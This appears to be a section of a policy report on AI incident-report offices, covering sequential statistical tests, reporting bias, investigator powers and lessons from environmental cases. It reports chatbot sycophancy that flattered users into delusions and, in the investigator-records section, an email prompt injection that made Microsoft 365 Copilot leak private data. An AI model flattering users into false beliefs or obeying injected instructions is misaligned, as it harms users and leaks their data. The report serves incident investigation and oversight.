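An office that recalculates its figures every week will eventually see a false alarm. If it runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate ten times, at even intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and further tests raise it.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, a companion paper by Dai and other colleagues, adapts a *sequential test*, which analysts can check after every report. It starts with reports of one kind of harm and asks whether some group of users accounts for too many of them. If μ is the group's share of the reports and μ⁰ is its share of all users, the test looks for evidence that

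μ > β × μ⁰

The administrator chooses β. If 10% of users have the new version and β is 2, the test checks whether that version accounts for more than 20% of the delusion reports. Most of the paper's groups are defined by age, sex or race, but the paper notes that a group could also be everyone who received a particular batch of medicine. The users of a model version are a similar kind of group.

People in one group may report more readily than others. The paper deals with this by assuming a limit, b, on how many reports the group makes for each real case of harm, compared with the average for all users. If the test shows that the group has more than β times its share of reports, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and the group over-reports by no more than 25%, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. The administrator cannot tell from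 the reports whether 25% is the right limit and needs other evidence for it.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. An analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each delusion report in turn. The money grows by 40% if the report is about the new version and shrinks by 10% if it is not. If the new version accounts for exactly 20% of the reports, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. By a result called Ville's inequality, someone who makes only fair or losing bets of this kind has at most a 10% chance of ever turning $1 into $10. The analyst can therefore check after every report and raise the alarm at $10, with at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

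If the new version really accounted for 40% of the reports, the analyst would typically reach $10 after about 32 reports. Testing 29 groups at once raises the threshold for each group to $290, but the winnings compound, so reaching it takes only about 80 reports. The paper's test also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes along.

In the earlier example, the new version accounted for 30 of the 130 delusion reports, or 23%. If it had 10% of the users, that would be 2.3 times its share of users, far less than the ratio of 6 suggests. With β at 2, the analyst would finish with about 64 cents, and there would be no alarm unless the money had reached $10 along the way. With β at 1.2 and bets of the same size, the analyst would finish with about $116. The reports are good evidence that the new version has more than its share of delusion reports, but not that it has twice its share.

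### Results on vaccines and mortgages

The paper first applied the betting test to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. It divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and allowed a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. With β at 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Published studies did not confirm the danger to young men until later.

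This test relied on hindsight because the researchers already knew which illness to look for, although doctors' case reports had drawn attention to it by early 2021. Myocarditis is also more common in young men generally, so while the test could show that they had a disproportionate share of the reports, other studies had to establish that the vaccine was responsible.

The second application used mortgage applications to three large US lenders in 2019. The researchers looked for groups in which lenders turned down unusually many applicants with healthy finances. Nobody had actually filed reports, so they simulated them from the 183,000 applicants whom lenders had refused. The table shows the betting test's average results when everyone who was refused complained:

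| β | Reports before the first alarm | True risk in the group identified, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 519 | 1.65 times |
| 1.4 | 1,073 | 1.72 times |
| 1.6 | 2,714 | 1.75 times |
| 1.8 | 9,977 | 1.89 times |

A slightly higher β can delay the alarm enormously. The paper recommends starting low and raising it later, which does not invalidate the test.

The researchers also simulated a less favorable case in which applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to complain. A faster but only approximately valid test, with β at 1.6, then flagged groups whose true risk averaged just 1.05 times the normal level. These groups complained more than others, but lenders had treated them hardly any worse. A statistical test can correct for this only if the administrator knows something about who reports.

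### Bias in who reports and when

The best way to fill in a missing denominator is to get the number of users from the developer. If that isn't available, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses substitutes suited to each kind of system. For a chatbot, these might be app downloads or survey results. Analysts can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible numbers of users, and if the conclusion changes, they should say they don't know the rate.

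Publicity can increase reports without a change in the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database receives more reports when AI attracts more attention, and may later receive fewer as AI failures become too ordinary to be news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google search data to adjust for public attention. But people also search for a problem because it is happening to them, so this adjustment could remove part of a real signal. Asking when the harm happened is more useful. If reports of harm that happened before a news story show the same pattern as reports of later harm, publicity is a less likely explanation. Publicity also helps people recognise real harm, as it did for some members of the Human Line.

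Because some incidents are reported late, the most recent weeks look safer than they were. Analysts can use past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come.

Copied reports are most misleading when an office counts them as independent. If 24 of the 30 delusion reports in the example were copies, six would remain out of 976, and the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.2. Staff should look for matching text, accounts and events, and count the people affected instead of the messages received. They should publish the result with and without the doubtful reports, so outsiders can judge the exclusions. But coordinated reports can still be true. A support group may encourage 20 members to report on the same day, and all 20 may have been harmed.

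It is harder to correct for people who never report. If a group has twice the average risk but reports half as readily, its share of the reports will look normal. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* predicts that public databases will over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers with the resources to complain. An office can calculate the number of reports per user for each language and region, then survey users where the rate is suspiciously low. Mozilla did something similar with a browser extension that collected people's experiences of YouTube's recommendations. It found that videos people regretted watching were a bigger problem for those who did not speak English.

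Analysts can also create a cluster by choosing its boundary after they have seen the reports. With 100 model versions and 50 kinds of harm, there are 5,000 combinations to test, so chance alone would produce many false alarms. An office should list its groups and harms beforehand and correct for the number of tests. It should also investigate reported patterns that it didn't list, but the reports that suggested a pattern can't also confirm it, as with Woburn's list of sick children. The office needs new reports or a different kind of evidence to do that.

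### Data that only the developer has

Most of these remedies depend on information that the developer has but an outside administrator lacks, such as how many people used each version, when the model changed, and what the system wrote. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system details and information about the system's tools as the main information that investigators need but public databases lack.

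Developers can also run A/B tests, which provide a better comparison than anything in the reports. An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If one group then sends many more complaints per user about delusions, the most likely explanation is the version it received.

A developer that runs its own reporting system can act on the results at once, but it can also ignore or hide them. An outside administrator can apply public or legal pressure, though it may struggle to pay its staff. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension for checking whether Uber underpaid its drivers, which no longer exists. A sensible compromise would be for an independent body to collect the reports, with a legal right to obtain from the developer:

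- the number of users and messages each week, by version, country and app
- the dates of changes to the model, its instructions and its safeguards
- confirmation that a reported conversation took place, and which version produced it
- the logs of conversations whose users have agreed to share them
- access to withdrawn versions, so that staff can try to reproduce a fault

The first two items contain no personal information. Companies may regard user numbers as a trade secret, but the sequential test needs only each version's share of users, so a developer could supply percentages and let an auditor check them.

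### Grouping reports automatically

Staff have to recognise that "my husband thinks he is a prophet" and "the chatbot said I broke encryption" may both describe delusions before they can count 30 reports of delusions. If they file the reports under five different headings, each heading may have too few to reach a threshold. The European Medicines Agency suggests treating two medical terms as synonyms if a person reporting on a single patient, without a specialist's help, could not reasonably choose between them. The same rule would suit an office that collects AI incident reports.

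Software is good at a simpler version of this task, matching a report to a known incident. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the known incidents by similarity. The correct incident was among the top three for 98.2% of test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword method. The program's rate was only 77.2% when it had just the titles. When the researchers trained it on reports in the order they had arrived, the rate reached 95.3% with the full training set.

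Those figures probably overstate how well it would handle complaints from the public. Most of the reports were news articles, and two articles about the same event usually mention the same company and place. Two strangers' private conversations with a chatbot may have no such details in common. They are also separate events, so a program that merged them into one incident would hide the pattern. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures, as one incident or many, as an unsolved problem. An office can avoid this choice by recording both the event and the kind of harm. Seven articles about Brooks would then count as one event, while seven people with similar delusions would count as seven events with the same kind of harm.

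A more serious limitation is that every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. The program always lists the closest matches, so the study could not show whether the program would detect something new. For example, it might have closely matched the puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 to earlier fan mail.

Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". But frequent changes to the categories make it difficult to compare one year with the next. If the office keeps the original text of each report, it can sort old reports again under the new categories.

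Software should also be able to label a report "no good match" and send it to a person. Staff could test this by removing every report of one known harm, such as delusions, from the system's records and resubmitting those reports as if they were new. If the software files most of them under "user satisfaction" or "technical fault" with high confidence, it would probably do the same with reports of a harm that nobody has named yet. Staff should also regularly read a random sample from the established categories, because misfiled reports will not show up under "other".

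## Investigating, answering reporters and auditing what was dismissed

Miguel Del Toral's memo about lead in Flint reached his supervisor and four state officials in June 2015, but the city did not warn residents for another three months. An AI incident report can stall in the same way after staff escalate it, unless someone has a duty to investigate and the power to act on the findings.

### What should follow escalation

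Each step in the table answers a failure in one of the environmental cases.

| Step | What it requires | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | The company keeps the relevant records from the day it hears of the report | Chisso kept the result of its cat experiment secret |
| Name an independent investigator | The investigator's job and budget do not depend on the party at fault | Chisso could stop Hajime Hosokawa's experiments because he worked for it |
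| Take reversible protective steps | Somebody reduces the danger before anyone has proved the cause | Japan's health ministry would not allow a ban on fish sales without proof that all the fish were toxic |
| Give a reasoned disposition | The reporter learns what staff checked and why they decided as they did | Massachusetts officials told Anne Anderson only that they could not test water at one person's request |
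| Allow an appeal | Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it | LeeAnne Walters had to find an EPA official and then a university engineer for herself |

Protective steps can be costly even when they are reversible. A ban on fish sales at Minamata in 1957 would have taken away fishing families' income while the cause was still uncertain, so any ban should have come with government compensation. A temporary measure should also lapse on a set date unless the investigator renews it.

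Whoever closes a report should state what the check could have missed and what new evidence would reopen the case. When Lathan Jefferson complained about rashes in May 2014, the EPA could have replied: "Flint's results so far meet the health limits, but we can't learn much about lead from them. The city will start testing for lead in July, and we will look at your complaint again then." This reply would have taken a few minutes to write and would have given a colleague a reason to look at the July results.

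Reporters should be able to appeal if they think staff overlooked evidence, answered a different question or relied on a test that could not have detected the problem. To keep the workload manageable, the office could allow one appeal per decision unless new evidence appears.

### Petitions, advisers and joint sampling

The United States already offers some of this to people who live near pollution. Anyone can petition the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), a federal health agency, to assess a suspected hazard, and nobody else has to sign. If the agency refuses, a regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Acting on requests* requires it to explain why in writing. No US channel for AI reports guarantees the public as much.

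However, ATSDR usually takes six to 12 months just to decide whether to accept a petition, and it cannot order a clean-up or change how a factory operates. Its assessments generally rely on other agencies' measurements instead of new tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR)* (2025). In March 2025 the government announced plans to merge the agency into a new body.

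Under section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, people can also petition the EPA to regulate a chemical or require testing of it. The EPA has 90 days to decide. If it refuses, it must publish its reasons, and the petitioner can go to court. The EPA granted four of the 19 petitions filed from 2007 to 2015, according to *TSCA Section 21 Petition Trends Pre- and Post-Lautenberg* (Hansen, 2024). That rate alone does not show whether the refusals were right.

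EPA's *TSCA Section 21* web page, which publishes petitions alongside the agency's replies, includes a January 2021 refusal of a petition for tests of 54 industrial chemicals. The EPA had decided that the petition did not show the tests were necessary. The petitioners asked it to reconsider, and it granted the petition that December, though they complained that it had agreed to much less testing than they wanted. Few people harmed by a chatbot could prepare such a case without a lawyer, but the deadline, the published reasons and the chance to ask for reconsideration would all suit an AI incident office.

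The federal Superfund programme cleans up the worst contaminated sites, and since 1986 nearby residents have been able to apply for a grant to hire their own technical adviser. One group at each site can initially receive up to $50,000, and normally contributes a fifth of the project's cost in money or volunteers' time. The adviser can explain official studies but cannot use the grant to collect new samples. Under those rules, Beverly Paigen could have explained the state's figures to Love Canal's residents, but the grant could not have paid for tests of their basements. There seems to be little systematic evidence on whether these advisers lead to better clean-ups.

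A similar grant could help a group of chatbot users hire someone who understands the company's technical replies. The grant should also pay for tests, since reproducing a chatbot's fault usually costs far less than drilling a well.

Joint sampling makes it harder for either side to dispute how the evidence was collected. Sampling by Flint residents and Virginia Tech helped change the state's position. In *split sampling*, a resident and an agency divide the same water sample and send the parts to different laboratories. But two laboratories that test water from a flushed tap will agree on a misleading result, so both sides need to choose beforehand a method that could detect the problem.

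For AI, the company, the investigator and the reporter's adviser could agree on a set of questions and put them to the version the reporter used. They should repeat each question many times. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 20 attempts on average, they have a 36% chance of missing it if they ask 20 times. Asking 60 times reduces that to about 5%.

### A wrong reassurance in East Chicago

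An official investigation can also leave people worse informed. In 1972 the city of East Chicago, Indiana, opened a public housing complex on the site of a former lead works. A later investigation found that 30% of the young children tested in the complex and a neighbouring area had high blood lead, compared with 10.9% statewide. In 1998 ATSDR recommended cleaning up the contaminated soil, but this was not done for years.

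In 2011 the agency reached a different conclusion. In its *Public Health Assessment for U.S. Smelter and Lead Refinery, Inc*, named after a nearby smelter, ATSDR told people that playing in the neighbourhood's soil was "not expected to harm people's health", citing declining blood lead among East Chicago's children. Yet in the same report it warned that several hundred of the neighbourhood's yards might still be contaminated.

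ATSDR's *Historical Blood Lead Levels in East Chicago, Indiana Neighborhoods* (2018) explains that the reassurance relied on data for the whole city. In the report's figures for 2005 to 2015, 27.5% of tests on children in the complex showed at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, compared with 13.0% across the city. Leaving out the three neighbourhoods near the smelter lowers the citywide rate only to 11.5%. The complex accounted for 6% of the tests, so even a large excess there barely changed the citywide rate.

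The 2011 report also claimed that nearly all of East Chicago's children were being tested. State data showed that only 5% to 20% were tested each year, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Gazette. In 2016, families in the complex learned that its soil contained lead and arsenic at more than 100 times the safe limit (Ropeik, Janzen and Chapman, 2017, *Blood, Lead & Soil*), and the city told them to move out.

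ATSDR's advice was therefore sound in 1998, but nobody with the power to act on it did so promptly. Its advice in 2011 was wrong. An independent investigator would have needed the power to act on its own advice after the first investigation, and somebody to check the data after the second.

ATSDR has made similar mistakes elsewhere. Its flawed advice on formaldehyde helped keep tens of thousands of hurricane survivors in contaminated trailers, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Subcommittee Looks At ATSDR Problems, Possible Solutions*. A House staff report, quoted in *Toxic Trailers* (2008) from Nancy Pelosi's office, found that families stayed in danger at least a year longer than necessary. In ATSDR's *Scientific Oversight and Management*, the agency's head acknowledged to Congress that its work had "not always been perfect" but expressed pride in its overall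 record.

Lewis and colleagues, campaigners who accused ATSDR of designing studies to be inconclusive, give two examples that would be useful in training investigators. In Columbia, Mississippi, ATSDR found no health risk without interviewing anyone who lived at the site. In Gray, Maine, federal officials tested residents' blood for solvents after they had received clean water, although such chemicals leave the blood within about half an hour. They also repeat a local activist's claim that ATSDR lost $15 million of EPA funding as punishment for helping residents in Uniontown, Ohio. The claim is second-hand, but in 1992 the EPA did pay for ATSDR from its own clean-up budget. An AI investigator's budget should not depend on a body that saves money when the investigator finds nothing.

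### Lead tests after Flint

Federal rules on lead in water now prohibit some of the practices that made Flint's tests misleading. According to EPA's *Technical Fact Sheet* (2024), cities may not tell residents to flush their taps before the water stands overnight, and must give them wide-mouthed bottles for the samples. At homes with lead service lines, which connect the house to the water main, residents must collect five litres in a row. The laboratory tests the first litre and the fifth, which is more likely to have been standing in the lead pipe, and the higher result counts.

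Which litre is tested could make a large difference to the amount of lead found. *Navigating Tap Sampling Changes Under the LCRI and LCRR*, by CDM Smith, an engineering firm that advises utilities, analysed 137 sets of samples from lead lines. The fifth litre contained two to four times as much lead as the first in 56% of the sets, and more than five times as much in another 18%.

The rule also lowers the lead level that requires a city to act, from 15 parts per billion to 10. Flint's official figure of 11, which the state reached by excluding two high readings, would have exceeded the new level. If the city could not find enough homes with lead pipes, the rule would count only the 60 highest eligible readings, and the figure would rise to 13. But states now have explicit authority to invalidate samples from the wrong kind of site, so they could still exclude a high reading. A city of Flint's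 size must still collect at least 60 samples.

Water systems do not have to comply with the new rule until 1 November 2027, according to Florida DEP's *Summary of Applicable Schedule Requirements*, and most of the older requirements apply until then. A trade association of water utilities has challenged the rule. A federal court heard the case on 30 September 2026, with the Trump administration and NRDC, an environmental group, both defending the rule, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well the new tests work in practice, more than 11 years after Walters's first reading.

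### What an AI investigator needs

A chatbot's transcript may not show why it gave a dangerous answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sets out the further records that might:

- the developer's standing instructions to the model, and anything it read from websites or files
- the model's written reasoning, answers and actions, with times
- the exact version and settings, so that investigators can try to reproduce the fault
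- a log of changes to the training, the model and the surrounding software
- for agents, which tools they used, what permissions they had and what errors occurred

The paper gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Public accounts do not show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An investigator would recommend a different repair in each case, and would need the logs to find out which occurred. Even the logs may not be enough, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

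Investigators can have little time before a developer deletes the relevant conversations. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. A typical Yellow Card patient would have reported after those 30 days. The paper recommends a limited default period that the developer can extend when an investigation requires it, with longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that make financial decisions. It also warns that regulators may lack the expertise to interpret what they receive. They could hire specialists, but should not borrow them from the company under investigation.

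### Protection for testers and employees

Outside researchers often test AI systems without the developer's permission, which may break the developer's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited tests of the most sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. A parent who tried to make a chatbot repeat its advice on self-harm could lose their account in the same way, and possibly the original transcript with it.

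The paper proposes two protections. Companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules for disclosing flaws. They would also let universities or non-profits approve researchers' accounts, or offer a fair appeal against suspension. This would be better than the companies' own access programmes, where personal connections seem to help applicants, according to Longpre and colleagues.

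Progress has been slow. In 2023 many AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find flaws, but more than a year later Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* called the results uneven. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that AI companies can make to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The promise is voluntary and protects researchers only from companies that make it. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop, but that policy does not stop companies from suing.

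In *coordinated disclosure*, a tester tells the developer about a flaw privately and they agree on when to publish it. Security researchers often allow 90 days, because publishing too early would help attackers. That reason is much weaker for a chatbot that encourages delusions, because a warning would mainly help users and their families. The delay should therefore be days or weeks. If the same questions produce the same fault in other companies' models, the tester should warn those companies too.

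Employees need protection because they may be the only people who can connect a user's complaint with internal evidence. Allan Brooks's support agent recognised a serious failure, but nobody told the safety team. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who raise concerns, mainly about catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover that agent. A broader law could protect any employee or contractor who reasonably believes that a report describes serious harm and sends only its case number to the independent investigator. The investigator could then request the records, so the employee would not have to leak a private conversation.

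### Withdrawing a model version

When the danger seems to come from one version of a model, the company can go back to an earlier one while the investigation continues. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering April 2025 update within four days of releasing it. But the version it restored was also too sycophantic, so a company should test the older version for the same fault before switching.

Withdrawing a model has other drawbacks. The older version may be worse at medicine or more vulnerable to attack, and some users become attached to a particular model. Milder measures, such as prompting people to take a break or switching off one feature, are easier to justify when the evidence is weak.

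Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update is causing two serious breakdowns a week, and the investigation will take eight weeks. If the company does nothing during that time, the expected harm is 1.6 breakdowns. A break reminder that prevents half of them would avert 0.8, and going back to a safe earlier version would avert all 1.6. The reminder is clearly worthwhile unless it annoys an enormous number of people. Withdrawing the update is harder to judge, because it depends on how much good the update is doing for everyone else.

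The investigator should be able to order such a measure, because otherwise the decision would rest with people who are also responsible for the number of daily users. The company should have the right to a fast appeal.

### Developers' objections

The strongest objection to preserving conversations is privacy. Investigators can answer most of it by preserving only the reported conversation and asking for separate consent before anyone reads it. But they can preserve a conversation only if it still exists, and keeping everyone's conversations for years in case of a complaint would be a serious intrusion. A short default retention period will lose some evidence. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing, which may be unacceptable where an agent can spend money or give medical advice.

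Developers also worry about trade secrets, because their instructions and change logs could help a competitor. For most reports, investigators need only the transcript and version number. In a severe case, the investigator could examine the instructions and change logs on the company's premises and publish the conclusion without the technical details. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests similar arrangements, but notes that private investigations need some public accountability, such as partial release of the data. Without it, the public could not spot a mistake like the one in East Chicago.

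A company may fear that the records it keeps, or its decision to withdraw a version, will be used against it in court. US federal courts generally do not accept a later safety measure as proof of negligence, and lawmakers could explicitly extend this rule to temporary measures taken during an AI investigation. They should not grant immunity in exchange for cooperation, because injured people might lose their only way to obtain compensation. The Minamata patients gave up future claims in 1959, and a court did not strike down that term until 1973.

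### Auditing closed reports

An office learns about its false alarms by investigating them, but it may never hear about the warnings it missed. Auditors can look for missed warnings by drawing a random sample of closed reports. For each report, they have to run the check that staff decided against as well as reread the file, because a second reader may share the first reader's prejudice.

Missed warnings may be rare, so the sample has to be fairly large. If staff wrongly closed one in 200 severe reports, an auditor would need to check 598 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $50 each, the checks would cost about $30,000. If the auditor found none, the true rate would probably be below 0.5%, but an office with 10,000 such reports might still have missed up to 50.

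Auditors can test for prejudice directly by submitting invented reports that are identical except for the reporter's apparent status. One version might come from a hospital consultant and the other from an unemployed person recently treated for psychosis. Economists test employers in much the same way, by sending matched job applications under different names. Auditors should use many different stories, send the two versions of each to different readers and decide at random who gets which.

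Suppose staff close 40% of the consultant's reports without a check, and the auditor wants to know whether they close 50% of the other person's. The number of reports needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two closure rates. The figure of 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false positive, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, n is 385, so the audit needs 770 reports in all. Smaller differences require many more.

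| Closure rate, high status | Closure rate, low status | Reports per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 95 | 190 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 | 770 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,531 | 3,062 |

At 15 minutes each, sorting the audit's 770 reports would take about 190 hours of staff time that could have gone to real people. A small office could spread the audit over a year, or run a smaller one that detects only large differences. Staff should know that the office uses planted reports, but not which ones they are. The auditor should reveal each planted report as soon as someone records a decision on it, before anyone contacts a company. If the office hides reporters' identities from first readers, the audit will also show whether later readers undo the benefit.

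Auditors can compare closure rates and delays in real reports with less effort, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose staff close 60% of minor reports and 20% of severe ones, whatever the language. If 80% of Spanish reports and 60% of English ones are minor, staff will close 52% of the Spanish reports and 44% of the English ones without treating anyone differently. Comparing reports of the same severity removes this gap but would also hide any prejudice in the severity scores, which is a good reason to use planted reports as well.

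After removing personal details, the office should publish every missed warning it finds, along with the original reason for closing the report and what the later check revealed. It should also publish the number and cost of its false alarms. Otherwise staff could avoid criticism for missed warnings by investigating everything.

### Four cases replayed

The table estimates what the whole procedure might have done in three real cases of harm and one false alarm, Brooks's claim to have broken modern encryption. The costs are rough guesses and cover only the first check.

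| Report | First check and cost | Likely decision | What happened in reality | Possible time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters's lead reading, February 2015 | Retest, and ask how the city treats its water; hundreds of dollars | Escalate within days | City's first lead advisory on 25 September 2015 | About six months |
| Anderson's request for a water test, before 1979 | Test for solvents; hundreds of dollars | Test at once, escalate if positive | State closed the wells in May 1979 | Several years, or none |
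| Brooks's complaint about ChatGPT, soon after 24 May 2025 | Search the transcript with existing software; a few hours' work | Escalate within days | OpenAI replaced the model on 7 August 2025 | Up to ten weeks |
| Brooks's warning about encryption, 15 May 2025 | Ask him to decode a message; minutes | Close with an explanation | One expert sent him puzzles, then stopped replying | Up to nine days for Brooks himself |

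In October 2014, after General Motors stopped using Flint's water, a phone call could have established that the city was not adding corrosion treatment. But somebody would have had to think of lead pipes when the complaint was about engine parts. Walters's later reading made the problem easier to recognize because it was about seven times the federal limit for lead. Even with that reading, an investigator would have needed the power to overrule the state's environment department and the emergency manager.

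Of the replayed cases, Woburn has the most uncertain outcome. Routine water tests in the early 1970s did not look for industrial solvents, and nobody knows how much the wells contained before 1979. An early test might have led to the wells being closed years sooner, or it might have wrongly reassured Anderson. A careful disposition of her report would at least have listed what the laboratory had not tested for.

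The transcript would have justified escalating Brooks's complaint, but one conversation could not show how many other people were affected. OpenAI might reasonably have waited for similar reports before withdrawing the model. It could have introduced break reminders immediately, although nobody knows how many delusions they would have prevented.

The encryption warning is an unusually easy false alarm to settle. The reply might have helped Brooks more than the agencies, by giving him a clear failure to weigh against ChatGPT's praise. A suspected cancer cluster could take months to investigate and frighten everyone on a street in the meantime.

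Hindsight makes all four results look better than they are. These cases are well known because somebody eventually established the facts, and the procedure was designed with their failures in mind, so it was almost certain to catch them. The table also leaves out similar reports that would have led nowhere. In the earlier invented example of medicine complaints, 438 reports contained detailed messages, and 40 of those reports were true. Looking up all 438 conversations at $50 each would cost about $550 per true report, and a $1,000 inquiry into each would cost nearly $11,000 per true report.

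A fairer test would use old case files that the readers did not recognise. Researchers could change the names and places, remove every document written after the date of the report, and mix a few confirmed warnings with many more unfounded ones. They could then count how many of each the readers escalated and estimate what the checks would have cost. If the readers escalated Walters's report along with nearly all the unfounded ones, the procedure would be little better than investigating everything.
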